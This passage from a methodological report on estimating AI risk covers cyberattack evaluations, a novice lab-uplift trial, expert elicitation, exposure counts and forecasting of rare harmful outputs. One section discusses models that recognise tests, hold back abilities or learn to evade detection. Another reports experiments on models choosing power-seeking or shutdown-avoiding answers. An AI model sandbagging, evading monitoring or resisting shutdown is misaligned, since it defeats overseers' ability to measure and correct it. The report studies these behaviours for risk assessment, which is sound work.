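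Even a large token budget may be too small to show a model's best performance. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that runs of *The Last Ones* used up to 100 million tokens, with a standard agent and common hacking tools. Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit, and AISI expected further gains beyond it. Testers can run the same task at several budgets to see whether the success rate levels off. If it is still rising at the largest budget, the highest measured rate is only a lower bound on the model's best performance.

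Working with a person can raise a model's result further. AISI's models worked alone on Zero Energy, and Help Net Security notes that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. If the pathway involves a criminal working with a model for several days, the test should include a person in that role.

The effect of a model recognising a test is harder to correct for. The model might hold back an ability, which would make it look less capable than it is. It might also follow the rules more carefully than in ordinary use, which would make its usual behaviour look safer than it is. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment, but this does not establish that the awareness changed the model's score, or by how much.

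More runs would not reveal such a bias, because it would affect every run in the same direction. METR had two better checks. It had access to the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before answering, and OpenAI told it about incidents during internal use. METR was partly reassured by the open misbehaviour it found, because finding it suggested that OpenAI could also detect worse misbehaviour. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because the model could have learned to evade detection. METR thinks outsiders cannot settle the question with ordinary tests before release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

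### From a simulated network to a real one

The capability term is the chance of success against a real target, which even a well-run test does not measure directly. *The Last Ones* had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off security alerts. The model also started with access to the network, which a real attacker would have to gain first. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had network access.

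Zero Energy was closer to a real company network, with endpoint protection (security software on each machine) and no planted route for the attacker, but it had no security team watching for intruders. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and one of the Windows defences was off for technical reasons. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal services that AISI had meant to protect.

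Each missing condition adds a factor to the estimate. Suppose attackers gain access to a network in 10% of attempts, the model then takes over 60% of the networks it enters, and defenders fail to stop half of those takeovers. The success rate per attempt is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.5, or 3%. AISI's runs provide evidence only about the 60%. If the share that defenders fail to stop could be anywhere from 5% to 90%, it contributes more uncertainty than the ten-run sample does.

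The results on defended systems are mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the company's own tests found no successful attacks against fully hardened targets. Peter Haigh of the UK National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the Zero Energy result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He also thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks without human help. Both views are reasonable, because many companies have weaker defences than the simulation.

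### A laboratory trial with novices

The most direct way to measure how well test scores translate into real success is to give people real tasks, with and without AI. In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site ran a randomised trial of this kind in biology to find out whether language models, which were scoring well on written biology tests, also helped novices in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues published the trial in February 2026.

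The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to two groups. One could use the internet but no language models, and the other could also use several models available in mid-2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. Both had eight weeks, all the materials they needed and minimal instructions. The core sequence had three tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus commonly used in gene therapy. These are among the skills a person would need to reconstruct a virus. The design therefore fixed the user, the tools, the safeguards, the time and the target.

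In the group with models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the group without. One more success in the first group would have erased most of the gap. A rough 95% interval for the ratio of the first rate to the second runs from 0.2 to 2.8. The trial found no significant effect on completion, but it could not rule out that the models more than doubled the chance.

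Hong and colleagues got a more precise estimate by pooling results from the individual tasks, which many more people completed. They estimated that the models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval of 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a modest reduction, no effect and a large increase. A harm estimate should use the whole range for uplift, rather than assume a value of 1 because the result was not statistically significant.

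The trial cannot show how much newer models would help. They may give better advice on failed experiments, and novices may have become better at using them. The trial also does not cover people with laboratory training, and because the researchers supplied the materials, it does not measure how hard they are to obtain. Repeating the trial with current models would address the first gap, and trials with other participants or tasks would address the other two.

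Experts had expected a larger effect. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which 77 people predicted the trial's outcome. Their median predictions were 12% completion without models and 27% with them. Virologists predicted 30% and 40%. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest with 8% and 16%. The subgroups were small, so the ranking is uncertain, but all three groups greatly overestimated how much the models would help. After learning the result, the respondents predicted that 7% of a group with models would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

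### How experts turn benchmark scores into probabilities

Because trials like this take months and are not possible for every pathway, analysts often ask experts to estimate real-world success from benchmark scores. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried this for one step of a cyberattack in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*.

In their scenario, a criminal group sends targeted phishing messages to a large company, gains access, installs malware, and then steals data or demands a ransom. The model of this scenario uses the four factors common in models of cyberattacks and splits the success rate into steps. The experts estimated only the chance that a group successfully creates and deploys malware, given that the phishing has worked and the group has access to the AI model's abilities. They did not estimate the chance of getting that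 access, for example by bypassing the safeguards, which was a separate factor. The question therefore fixed both the number of attackers and their access.

The researchers used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. They ranked the exercises by how long the fastest human team had taken and chose five, with times ranging from 7 to 330 minutes. For each one, the experts assumed that it was the hardest exercise a model could solve and estimated the group's chance of success with that model's help. They wrote down an estimate, discussed it with others and then revised it, spending 15 minutes on each exercise. The researchers averaged the answers and fitted a curve through them, so that an analyst could read off a probability for a model of any ability.

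The experts received a baseline of 25%, the chance that professional forecasters had estimated for a group without AI. They put the chance at 30% to 35% with models current at the time, such as OpenAI's o1, and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest exercises. If nothing else in the scenario changed, expected damage with the more capable model would be 1.6 to 2.6 times the baseline without AI.

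The evidence behind these numbers is thin. Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded the responses of two experts who had misunderstood what was asked. The remaining experts disagreed widely, and the 25% figure they were given may also have anchored their answers. The mapping is best treated as a way to make a judgement explicit and open to checking. It does not turn a benchmark score into a measured success rate, and the laboratory trial shows how inaccurate expert judgement can be.

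*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach from one step to whole scenarios, and a companion paper applied it to nine models of cyberattacks. Experts give a most likely value and an interval for each quantity, including the number of attackers and the damage. For the capability term, an analyst should use only the estimates of success at each step, even if the experts inferred the number of attackers from the same benchmark.

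### Forecasts that assume a capability, then a safeguard

Experts can also estimate the total risk under an assumed capability without modeling each step. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), a Forecasting Research Institute study, surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters. They estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then revised the estimate under thirteen hypothetical levels of AI capability, and again under hypothetical safeguards.

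The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives these medians for the experts:

| What the experts assumed | Chance of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of several teams of virologists on a written troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
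| The same, with safeguards on AI models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

In the last row, AI companies protect their models against jailbreaking (tricks that get around a model's refusals), and the law requires sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA to check their customers and orders. Based on these medians, the two measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. This estimate is a judgement about hypothetical safeguards that work as described, and nobody has measured their effect.

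The forecasts fix capability but not exposure. Each respondent had to make their own assumption about how many people would try to cause an epidemic in 2028. One may have assumed that better AI would only make each attempt likelier to succeed, while another assumed it would also lead more people to try. The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% may therefore include a change in exposure, the size of which can't be determined from the answers.

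Most respondents had expected AI to match the best virologists on the test, one of the assumed capabilities, only after 2030, but the institute and its partner SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. Taken literally, the conditional forecast would then put the risk near 1.5%. Yet in Parry and colleagues' later survey, the median forecast for a similar event was still 0.3% before respondents learned the trial's result. The comparison is loose because the two surveys had different groups of respondents and the later definition also counted outbreaks with $1 trillion in damage. Still, it suggests that people may react less to a real test score than they predicted when it was hypothetical.

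The later survey also shows how a measured uplift might affect the total risk. Respondents imagined a new trial in which 25% of novices with models succeeded, compared with 5% of those without. Their median forecast of an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so a fivefold rise in success roughly doubled the forecast risk. When they imagined a 50% success rate, the forecast rose to 1.3%. Both answers fit a simple model in which about a third of the original risk comes from people with novices' skills and grows in proportion to their success rate, while the rest stays the same. The respondents may have reasoned differently, but the arithmetic shows why an analyst should apply an uplift only to the pathway it was measured on.

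An analyst can separate exposure from the rest of such a forecast by asking separately for the number of people who would try, the chance that one attempt succeeds with the assumed AI, and the chance that a success causes an epidemic. Respondents who disagree about the total can then see whether they disagree about the technology or about how many people would misuse it.

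## Estimating how many people and occasions deployment will reach

Testers can measure what a system does on one occasion before it launches. The number of occasions depends on who adopts the system, what they use it for and how long they keep using it. The operator's usage records contain some of this information, but outsiders rarely see them, and none exist before launch.

### What to count

The pathway determines what an analyst should count, and users are often the wrong choice:

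| Pathway | What to count | Problem with counting users |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot gives someone bad advice about an illness | Conversations about illness | Many users never ask about it |
| A self-driving car hits someone | Miles driven | Pedestrians and other drivers are not users |
| Police arrest the wrong person after a facial recognition search | Arrests that follow a search | The users are police officers |
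| Criminals use a model to attack companies | Attempted attacks | A few attackers can make many attempts |
| An agent that runs on a schedule deletes files | Runs | One user can start thousands of runs |
| A companion chatbot makes someone dependent on it | Years of use, added up over all users | Someone who leaves after a day counts as much as someone who stays all year |

Automated runs include the developer's own tests, which can create exposure before release.

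Attackers are the hardest group to count because they hide. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) cites a Verizon report on data breaches that drew on Anthropic's records of 793 malicious actors between March 2025 and February 2026. That number is a minimum because it leaves out attackers whom Anthropic did not catch and those who used only other companies' models.

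When use is growing quickly, the date of the count matters too. ChatGPT had about 300 million weekly users in January 2025 and about 850 million in December, according to figures that Mengesha and colleagues collected. If growth was steady, the average over the year was 575 million, or about 30 billion user-weeks. An analyst who multiplied the December figure by 52 would get 44 billion, almost 50% more.

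### Why the number of users is not enough

Suppose a chatbot has a million users. A tenth of them have 40 conversations a week and the rest have one, for a total of 4.9 million conversations a week. If another million people join and each have one conversation a week, the number of users doubles but the number of conversations rises by only 20%. If half of the heavy users leave instead, the chatbot loses 5% of its users and 41% of its conversations.

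The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) faces a similar problem because people take in different amounts of a pollutant. In *Exposure Assessment Tools by Tiers and Types*, the EPA advises assessors to report both the mean and the median when they differ substantially. The chatbot's mean is 4.9 conversations per user and its median is one. Only the mean gives the right total when multiplied by the number of users. The median would give a million conversations, about a fifth of the true number.

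Neither figure describes the people at greatest risk. For them, EPA uses a high-end estimate, at or above the 90th percentile of exposure. For quick screening, it uses a bounding estimate, the highest exposure possible. EPA's *Uncertainty and Variability* also recommends splitting a population into groups and warns against averaging across two distinct groups. The average of 4.9 conversations a week doesn't match any user of this chatbot, so an analyst should estimate heavy and light users separately.

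ChatGPT's user total is fairly well known, but how those users divide between harmless and risky uses is mostly unknown. One exception comes from OpenAI, which reported in October 2025 that around 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Among 850 million users, that is about 1.3 million people a week. OpenAI cautioned that small differences in measurement matter a great deal for events this rare. With the same user total, a true share of 0.10% would mean 850,000 people, and 0.20% would mean 1.7 million. Mengesha and colleagues found that the public has no such data for most kinds of AI harm.

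### Crash counts without miles

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that a count of harmful events does not show how well a system performs unless the analyst also knows the exposure. For automated driving, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration requires companies to report certain crashes but does not adjust the counts for miles driven. A company whose cars drive more miles has more chances to crash, so its count can rise even if its cars are as safe as before.

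Companies testing self-driving cars in California had to report both their miles and their disengagements, the occasions when automated driving was cut short. An analyst can therefore calculate a disengagement rate for each company, but the rates are hard to compare because one company may test on quiet roads and another in city traffic. The state says the reports are not meant for comparing companies.

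Simple crash rates can be misleading, as in the figures Mengesha and colleagues give for Waymo, the largest US operator. Waymo accounts for 68% of the crash reports and about 49% of the industry's miles, which would give it 2.2 times as many reported crashes per mile as the rest of the industry. This comparison cannot show whether Waymo's cars are less safe, because the two shares come from different sources and may cover different periods. Waymo may also drive on busier streets or report its crashes more completely.

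Lin and colleagues consider a study of 7.14 million Waymo miles stronger evidence because it compared crashes per mile with benchmarks for human drivers. Its conclusions still apply only to places and conditions like those it covered. Waymo staff took part in the study, which is a common difficulty because the operator usually has both the best exposure data and an interest in the result. Lin and colleagues recommend that operators publish their definitions and methods and that outsiders repeat the analysis where they can. They also want developers to plan what to record before launch, because missing exposure data may be impossible to recover later.

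### More dangerous or more widely used?

Mengesha and colleagues define exposure as "the opportunity for harm to occur". They designed their framework to show whether a rise in harm comes from a more dangerous system or from wider deployment. The analyst first writes a question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count, and over what period. For self-driving cars, the question is how many incidents involving injury or property damage occur per million miles on US public roads in a calendar year.

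The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure in two periods, using the best available tier of evidence:

| Tier | Evidence | Example or condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One authoritative source | Crash reports that the law requires |
| 2 | Several partial sources combined | Census data combined with a survey on scams |
| 3 | A range from experts | No public figures support even a rough estimate |
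| 4 | No estimate | The plausible range exceeds a factor of 100, or the experts cannot agree |

The result is only as certain as the less certain of the two estimates. Refusing to estimate at Tier 4 makes sense when measuring a trend, because a range that wide could hide a rise or a fall. Someone estimating total harm should still report the range, since it shows how little is known about exposure.

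If H is harm, E is exposure, and 1 and 2 are the two periods, the trend in harm per unit of exposure is

ln(H₂/H₁) − ln(E₂/E₁).

A positive result means harm grew faster than exposure. In the framework, a trajectory is "Escalating" if exposure and harm per unit are both rising, and "Receding" if both are falling. It is "Mitigating" if exposure is rising while harm per unit falls, and "Concentrating" if exposure is falling while harm per unit rises. If the evidence can't establish both trends, the trajectory is "Unclassifiable".

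The word "Mitigating" can be falsely reassuring, because total harm still grows if exposure rises faster than harm per unit of exposure falls. Harm per unit can also fall without any improvement in the system, for example because new users ask about less risky subjects than early users did.

### Self-driving crashes in 2024 and 2025

For the harm, Mengesha and colleagues used the crashes that companies must report to NHTSA. This is Tier 1 evidence, although more than one company may report the same crash. They had no official count of miles, so they combined partial sources (Tier 2):

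1. An industry association had published running totals of 44 million miles by about June 2023, 70 million by June 2024 and 145 million by May 2025. Straight lines between these totals give about 57 million miles in 2024.
2. For the end of 2025, they used Waymo's announcements that it had driven 100 million miles by July 2025 and 200 million by February 2026. A straight line between these puts Waymo at about 170 million by December.
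3. They scaled Waymo's total up to the whole industry using its two shares, 49% of miles and 68% of crash reports. Averaging the two results gives about 300 million miles, of which about 187 million fell in 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 relative to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 537 | 1,021 | 1.9 times |
| Miles driven | 57 million | 187 million | 3.3 times |
| Crashes per million miles | 9.4 | 5.5 | 0.58 times |

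Crashes nearly doubled, but miles more than tripled, so the crash rate fell by about 42%. The framework classifies this as Mitigating.

The third step is the weakest. Using Waymo's share of crash reports to estimate miles assumes that its cars crash as often per mile as its competitors' cars, but the crash rate is what the analyst is trying to estimate. Even so, the 2025 rate is below the 2024 rate whether the analyst uses the 68% share alone or the 49% share alone. With the 68% share, the industry drove about 137 million miles in 2025 and had 7.5 crashes per million miles. With the 49% share, it drove about 234 million miles and had 4.4 crashes per million.

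Mengesha and colleagues also gave each estimate an uncertainty factor. A factor of 1.5 for miles means a 95% chance that the true number is between two-thirds and one and a half times the estimate. With that factor for miles and 1.1 for crashes, their simulation gave a 91% chance of Mitigating and a 2% chance of Escalating. Under the same assumptions, the 95% interval for the change in the crash rate runs from a 68% fall to a 4% rise. The factors are rough judgements and cover only errors in the counts. If companies moved to easier roads in 2025, the rate could have fallen without the cars becoming safer.

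### When harm and exposure come from the same source

In the framework's main example, Mengesha and colleagues asked how many US conversations there are in which a user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages or fails to discourage them.

The exposure estimate started with ChatGPT's weekly users and scaled them to US users of all chatbots, using the US share of users and ChatGPT's share of web traffic. This gave 34 million weekly users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. Applying OpenAI's 0.15% to each week produced about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The harm estimate multiplied these conversations by the share of bad responses in OpenAI's own tests, estimated at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, a factor of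 1.7, while exposure tripled, so the classification was again Mitigating.

Here the harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by a failure rate, so dividing harm by exposure gives the failure rate back. It is 60% in 2024 and about 33% in 2025, the average of the three assumed rates weighted by the number of conversations. The improvement was therefore an input from OpenAI's tests, and the exposure estimate provides no separate evidence for it. The simulation, which gave a 59% chance of Mitigating, also treated errors in harm and exposure as independent, although an error in the number of users would affect both and largely cancel out of the rate.

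Such an error is likely, because the paper's figure of 243 million weekly users is close to its estimate of 249 million US adults who use the internet at all. Teenagers account for some of the users, but the method also counts people twice if they use both ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. The estimate of total harm is therefore probably too high, even if the trend in the rate is right.

The method also assumes that people use every chatbot as they use ChatGPT. EPA lists surrogate data, such as ChatGPT data used for other chatbots, as a common source of uncertainty. Many of the best-known suicide cases involve teenagers, and character-based chatbots are popular with teenagers. Character.AI, the largest of these chatbots, had only 45 million monthly users in 2025, so an average across all chatbots could hide a much higher risk among its users.

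### Miles and repository stars as denominators

Where the law does not require reports, analysts often rely on public databases of news stories. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted methods from disease surveillance to one of these, the AI Incident Database. They adjusted its counts for reporting delay, exposure and media attention, then judged whether a type of harm was rare, expanding or established.

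The correction for delay uses how long past incidents took to reach the database. If only a fifth of a month's incidents normally arrive by the end of that month, three reports give an estimate of 15 incidents. A fourth report would raise the estimate to 20, so the latest months are the least certain. For deepfakes, which are AI-made fake images, audio or video of people, Abraham and colleagues found that about 98% of recent incidents arrive within four months. They adjust only the last four months and never multiply a count by more than five.

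The exposure measure for self-driving cars is miles driven in California. Between December 2020 and November 2024, companies reported 23.4 million miles there, and the database recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly rate fell while the number of incidents stayed flat. This suggests that growth in driving offset a fall in risk, but the evidence is weak because a trend at least that strong would appear by chance 27% of the time (p = 0.274).

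The rate of 1.67 is also less than a fifth of the 9.4 that Mengesha and colleagues calculated for 2024 from mandatory reports. News stories miss most minor crashes, which lowers the 1.67 figure. But its incidents come from several jurisdictions while its miles come only from California, which raises it.

News counts may not even show when crashes become more or less common. From month to month, they correlated at only 0.12 with the collisions that companies had to report in California. The robotaxi company Cruise had six to eight collisions a month before it suspended operations in October 2023, and nearly none afterward. The news-based measure of risk rose over the same period because the suspension attracted so much coverage. Abraham and colleagues concluded that people who know the industry need to interpret such data.

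Deepfakes have no equivalent of miles driven, so Abraham and colleagues used stars on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and can mark a project with a star. They added up the stars of eight popular deepfake tools and halved the weight of each star every 24 months, on the assumption that tools become obsolete. In simplified form, their model is

log(expected incidents) = time trend + media attention + log(star index).

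The last term has no coefficient to estimate, so the model assumes that doubling the index doubles the expected number of incidents. That assumption is hard to defend, because stars reflect programmers' interest in a tool, and one person can use a single tool to make thousands of deepfakes.

The choice of denominator strongly affects the result. From February to September 2025, the database recorded 13.2 deepfake incidents a month, more than in any earlier period. After adjustment for stars and media attention, the risk was close to its long-run average. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether the risk had really returned to normal or the star index had just grown faster than the number of incidents. Adjusting for media attention has a similar problem, since a real wave of deepfakes would also make people search for the word.

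### Faults in the data and their signs

**Incident counts are lower bounds.** The AI Incident Database had 2 entries on chatbots and self-harm from 2024 and 12 from 2025, but the assessed number of harmful conversations rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Almost all of the increase came from two entries: a statement by OpenAI about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and an assessment of harmful chatbot personas. A jump that depends on one or two entries suggests that the database has mixed single events with general reports. A similar database run by the OECD had 77 matches for 2025, but three cases remained after Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and general articles.

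Complaint counts give only a lower bound on fraud, so a rise in complaints between two years does not establish that fraud increased. The FBI received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025. Older surveys suggest that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to an official body or consumer bureau. If that share had risen to 7.3%, complaints would have grown this much even with no increase in fraud.

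**Survey questions and reporting rules change.** In an October 2025 survey, 35% of US adults aged 18 to 49 said they used AI at least weekly for mental health support. In a December survey, 32% of all US adults said they had used a chatbot for health information. These figures don't show a decline, because the surveys covered different ages and asked about different uses. Similarly, the FBI added a section on AI to its report for 2025, which counted about 4,400 investment fraud complaints that mentioned AI, but there is no matching figure for 2024. Analysts should check the wording, population and period before comparing percentages. When a question has to change, asking both versions once over the same period will show how much of the difference comes from the wording.

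**Denominators miss relevant people or occasions.** Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how often AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial companies succeed. In Verizon's latest data, about 96% of recorded incidents at these companies were confirmed breaches, compared with 34% across the financial sector. Large companies probably deal with failed attacks internally, so Verizon never learns of them. If an analyst treated recorded incidents as all attempted attacks, nearly every attack on a large financial company would appear to succeed.

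Another sign is a denominator that stays flat while the activity grows. For deepfake investment scams, the number of Americans online is easy to find, but it has barely changed since 2023. If scammers sent twice as many messages and fooled the same share of recipients, the number of victims per American online would double, and the scams would look more persuasive even though they had only become more common. Mengesha and colleagues left both the cyberattacks and the scams unclassified because nobody has a reliable count of the attempts.

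### Forecasting adoption

Future exposure is uncertain even when past figures are reliable. ChatGPT's weekly users grew from 140 million in January 2024 to 300 million in January 2025. A forecaster who assumed that it would keep adding the same number of users each month would have predicted about 450 million by December 2025, and one who assumed the same percentage growth would have predicted about 600 million. The actual figure was about 850 million, so a range between the two forecasts would have been too low. A better range would also account for the size of the errors in earlier forecasts for similar products.

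Mengesha and colleagues used three growth rules to estimate the spread of facial recognition among US police. The last available survey, from 2020, found it in 54 of 268 cities, or 20%. They fitted a straight line to all the data since 2003 for the low estimate, drew a line through the 2016 and 2020 figures for the central one, and assumed growth of 16% a year for the high one. For 2025, they report a central estimate of 32% and a range of 25% to 56%. The top of the range appears too high, since growth of 16% a year from their high figure of 31% for 2023 gives only 42% by 2025.

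The share of cities that have adopted the technology is also a poor measure of how many people face a search. Police searches with one commercial product reportedly doubled in about a year, while the central estimate of the share of jurisdictions rose only from 25% to 27%. An analyst who forecast adoption by counting police departments would have missed most of the growth in searches.

Forecasts should start from what people use a system for, since they may not use it for everything it can do. Chatbots could already answer health questions in 2024, but the share of US adults who used them for health information was about 16% that year and 32% in 2025. A product's official purpose is also an unreliable guide to how people use it. Of the people who used chatbots for health information in 2025, around 72% had used ChatGPT and only 15% had used a product from a healthcare provider, so a forecast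 limited to medical products would have left out most of the exposure.

### Decisions that nobody has made yet

Some of the doubt about future exposure comes from decisions that the developer has yet to make. Suppose a company has built an agent and is choosing among three release conditions. Its analysts make these invented forecasts for the first year:

| Release condition | Best guess | Range |
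|---|---|---|
| Company staff only | 80,000 runs | 50,000 to 100,000 |
| 1,000 vetted businesses | 10 million runs | 5 million to 20 million |
| Public service | 800 million runs | 200 million to 3 billion |

The range in each row reflects uncertainty about adoption, which better market research could narrow. The differences between rows depend on which option the company chooses, so research can't narrow them. If the analysts gave each option a probability of one-third, the average would be 270 million runs, which is 27 times the best guess for vetted access and a third of the best guess for a public service. Because that average describes none of the options, the company needs a separate estimate for each row, with no probabilities assigned to the options.

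Whether a decision should be assigned a probability depends on who will read the estimate. The developer does not need the probability that it will choose a public release, but an insurer that cannot control that decision may. The developer can assign a probability to a competitor's launch or a new law. A government deciding whether to pass that law should instead see one scenario with it and one without.

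Scenarios should also state which later changes are possible. A company that runs a public service can cap the number of runs or shut the service down, and can see the effect in its own records. Once people can download the model, the company can no longer limit use or measure the effect. Abraham and colleagues point out that programmers had copied deepfake tools thousands of times on GitHub before any authority could act, and that nobody can recall software from anonymous users around the world. A scenario with downloadable weights should therefore include continued use after the developer withdraws the model.

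## Scaling a measured failure rate to the volume of real use

After choosing a release condition and forecasting how much people will use the system, a developer can multiply the forecast volume by the failure rate from its tests to estimate the number of failures. A test covers thousands of conversations, while a popular product handles billions, so a failure too rare to appear in the test can still happen thousands of times in use.

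### What a test without failures rules out

Suppose each conversation fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that one conversation goes well is 1 − p, so the chance that n conversations all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The same formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate p after a test with no failures. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which n conversations would have only a 5% chance of showing no failures. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is approximately 3/n.

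If testers run 100,000 conversations and see no failures, the true rate could be as high as 3 in 100,000. A billion conversations would then contain 30,000 failures. But the true rate could also be far lower:

| True failure rate | Chance that 100,000 tests show no failures | Expected failures in a billion conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 100,000 | 5% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 37% | 10,000 |
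| 1 in 1 million | 90% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 99% | 100 |

The developer in this example knows the volume exactly, so all of the spread in its estimate, from 100 or fewer failures to 30,000, comes from the capability term. To bring the upper bound down to 100, the testers would need to run 30 million conversations without a failure.

The expected number of failures is close to the chance of at least one failure only when both are small. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, give the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. The average is one harmful answer a day. Their approximation puts the daily chance of at least one harmful answer at 100%, but the exact chance is 63%, because some days have several harmful answers and 37% have none.

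The bound of 3/n also assumes that the testers recognise every failure and that their conversations are independent samples of real use. If their grading software misses half the failures, the bound doubles. If they write 100 prompts and run each one 1,000 times, they learn a lot about those prompts but much less about others.

### Elicitation probabilities

A pass-or-fail test treats a query that nearly produced a harmful answer the same as one that never would. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the difference to forecast failures that the test did not show. Their method, developed mainly at Anthropic, has five steps:

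1. Estimate each test query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that a single answer to it shows the harmful behaviour. Testers can sample many answers to the same query, or calculate the probability that the model gives one particular harmful answer.
2. Keep the ten highest values. In a test of 1,000 queries, the highest is roughly the level that one query in 1,000 reaches, and the tenth highest is the level that one in 100 reaches.
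3. Convert each probability p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
4. Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the fraction of queries that score above ψ. The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores.
5. Extend the line to the volume of real use. One query in n should score above −(ln n + b)/a, which the analyst converts back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, for which the line is nearly straight at high scores. A model's scores may not be of this type, so the assumption needs testing.

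Suppose, for illustration, that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁴, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻³. A tenfold increase in queries has then shrunk the exponent from 4 to 3, or to three-quarters of its size. On a straight line, each further tenfold increase shrinks it by the same factor, to 2.25 and then about 1.69. The forecast elicitation probability for the most dangerous query in 100,000 is therefore 10⁻¹·⁶⁹, or about 2%.

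Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among all n queries. Behaviour frequency is the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50%. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model answers each query once. It extends the earlier formula to queries with different probabilities:

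1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Aggregate risk can be high even if each query is unlikely to produce a harmful answer. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful answer, the expected number of harmful answers is 10, and at least one is nearly certain. An estimate of total harm needs this expected number, which is the number of queries times the average probability of a harmful answer. The risk from the worst single query matters more when attackers can find a prompt that works and reuse it.

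### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiments, a language model wrote 100,000 queries intended to draw out harmful information on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. The researchers measured how likely four Claude models were to give a specific harmful answer. They made forecasts by fitting a line to the ten highest scores from 100 to 1,000 queries, then compared the forecasts with results from 10,000 or more. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

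| Forecast | Typical error, line through the ten highest scores | Typical error, normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | Factor of 47 | Factor of 235 |
| Behaviour frequency | Factor of 6 | Factor of 4,500 |
| Aggregate risk | Factor of 19 | Factor of 330 |

These factors are converted from the average errors that Jones and colleagues report on a logarithmic scale. The line was clearly better than the baseline, but an error of a factor of 47 is large for a harm estimate. The researchers also report that 72% of worst-query forecasts were within a factor of 10, so some of the others must have been wrong by far more. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

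A smaller experiment was closer to real use. The researchers sampled at least 100 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and searched them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. Forecasts of worst-query risk were typically off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with about 3 for using the highest value in the test set. The higher probabilities involved probably explain part of the improvement over the main experiments, because a forecast of 40% cannot be too low by more than a factor of 2.5.

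The method also worked for ordinary instructions not meant to cause harm. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different system prompts, which are standing instructions for a particular job, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The worst-query forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average. For questions on which no test prompt had pushed the probability of the bad answer above 50%, the average error was 14 points. A model's choice on such a question may not match what it would do as an agent.

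None of these experiments covered a deployment more than three orders of magnitude larger than its test set. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of queries, at least six orders of magnitude more than a test set of 1,000, but they did not check this because it would have been too expensive. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, so the experiments do not show what happens when people start asking different kinds of questions.

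### Later tests and cheaper estimates

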